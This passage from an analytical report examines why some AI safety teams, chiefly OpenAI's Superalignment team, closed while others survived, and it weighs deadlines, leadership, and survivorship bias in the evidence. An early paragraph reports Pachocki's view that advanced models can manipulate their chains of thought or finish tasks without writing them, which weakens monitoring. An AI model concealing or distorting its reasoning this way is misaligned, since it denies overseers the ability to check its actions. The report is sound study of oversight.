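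Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was not confident that such work was keeping up. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) summarises an essay he published on the day the company announced its research intern. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' chains of thought. Advanced models can manipulate this reasoning, and they sometimes finish complicated tasks without writing any. This is much gloomier than Shah's estimate, nine months earlier, that such monitoring would stay useful for four or five years.

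Pachocki thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. But he also thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defensive systems. Kahn points out that OpenAI does not entirely resolve this conflict. The March 2028 date adds to it, because slowing down for safety would make that date harder to meet.

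### How much so few cases can prove

OpenAI's Superalignment team and ASAT differed on all six factors in the table. Any one or any combination of them could explain the two outcomes, so there are 63 possible explanations. The other cases make some of these less likely but cannot rule out many. For example, a team can close without a deadline, but the deadline could still have contributed to the Superalignment team's closure.

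The cases are not independent. All the teams that closed were at OpenAI, where Altman was chief executive throughout except for a few days in November 2023, so their closures may reflect one company's habits. Leike was involved in two of the cases, and he might have done well at Anthropic because of what he learned at OpenAI, whatever the two companies' policies on deadlines. The teams also did different jobs, so a factor that mattered for one may not have mattered for another.

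The available evidence is also biased towards teams that survive. ASAT and Anthropic publish their own accounts of what they have achieved and why they changed course. The Superalignment team had less than a year to produce results and never published a final report. Much of what is known about its last months comes from people unhappy enough to speak to a reporter. A small safety team that Google or Anthropic closed quietly might never be reported, which would make OpenAI look unusually unstable.

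Staff at surviving teams also have reasons to be discreet. Brundage wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there, and that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic probably face similar pressures, so their public updates may leave out disputes over compute or management that would help outsiders test these explanations.
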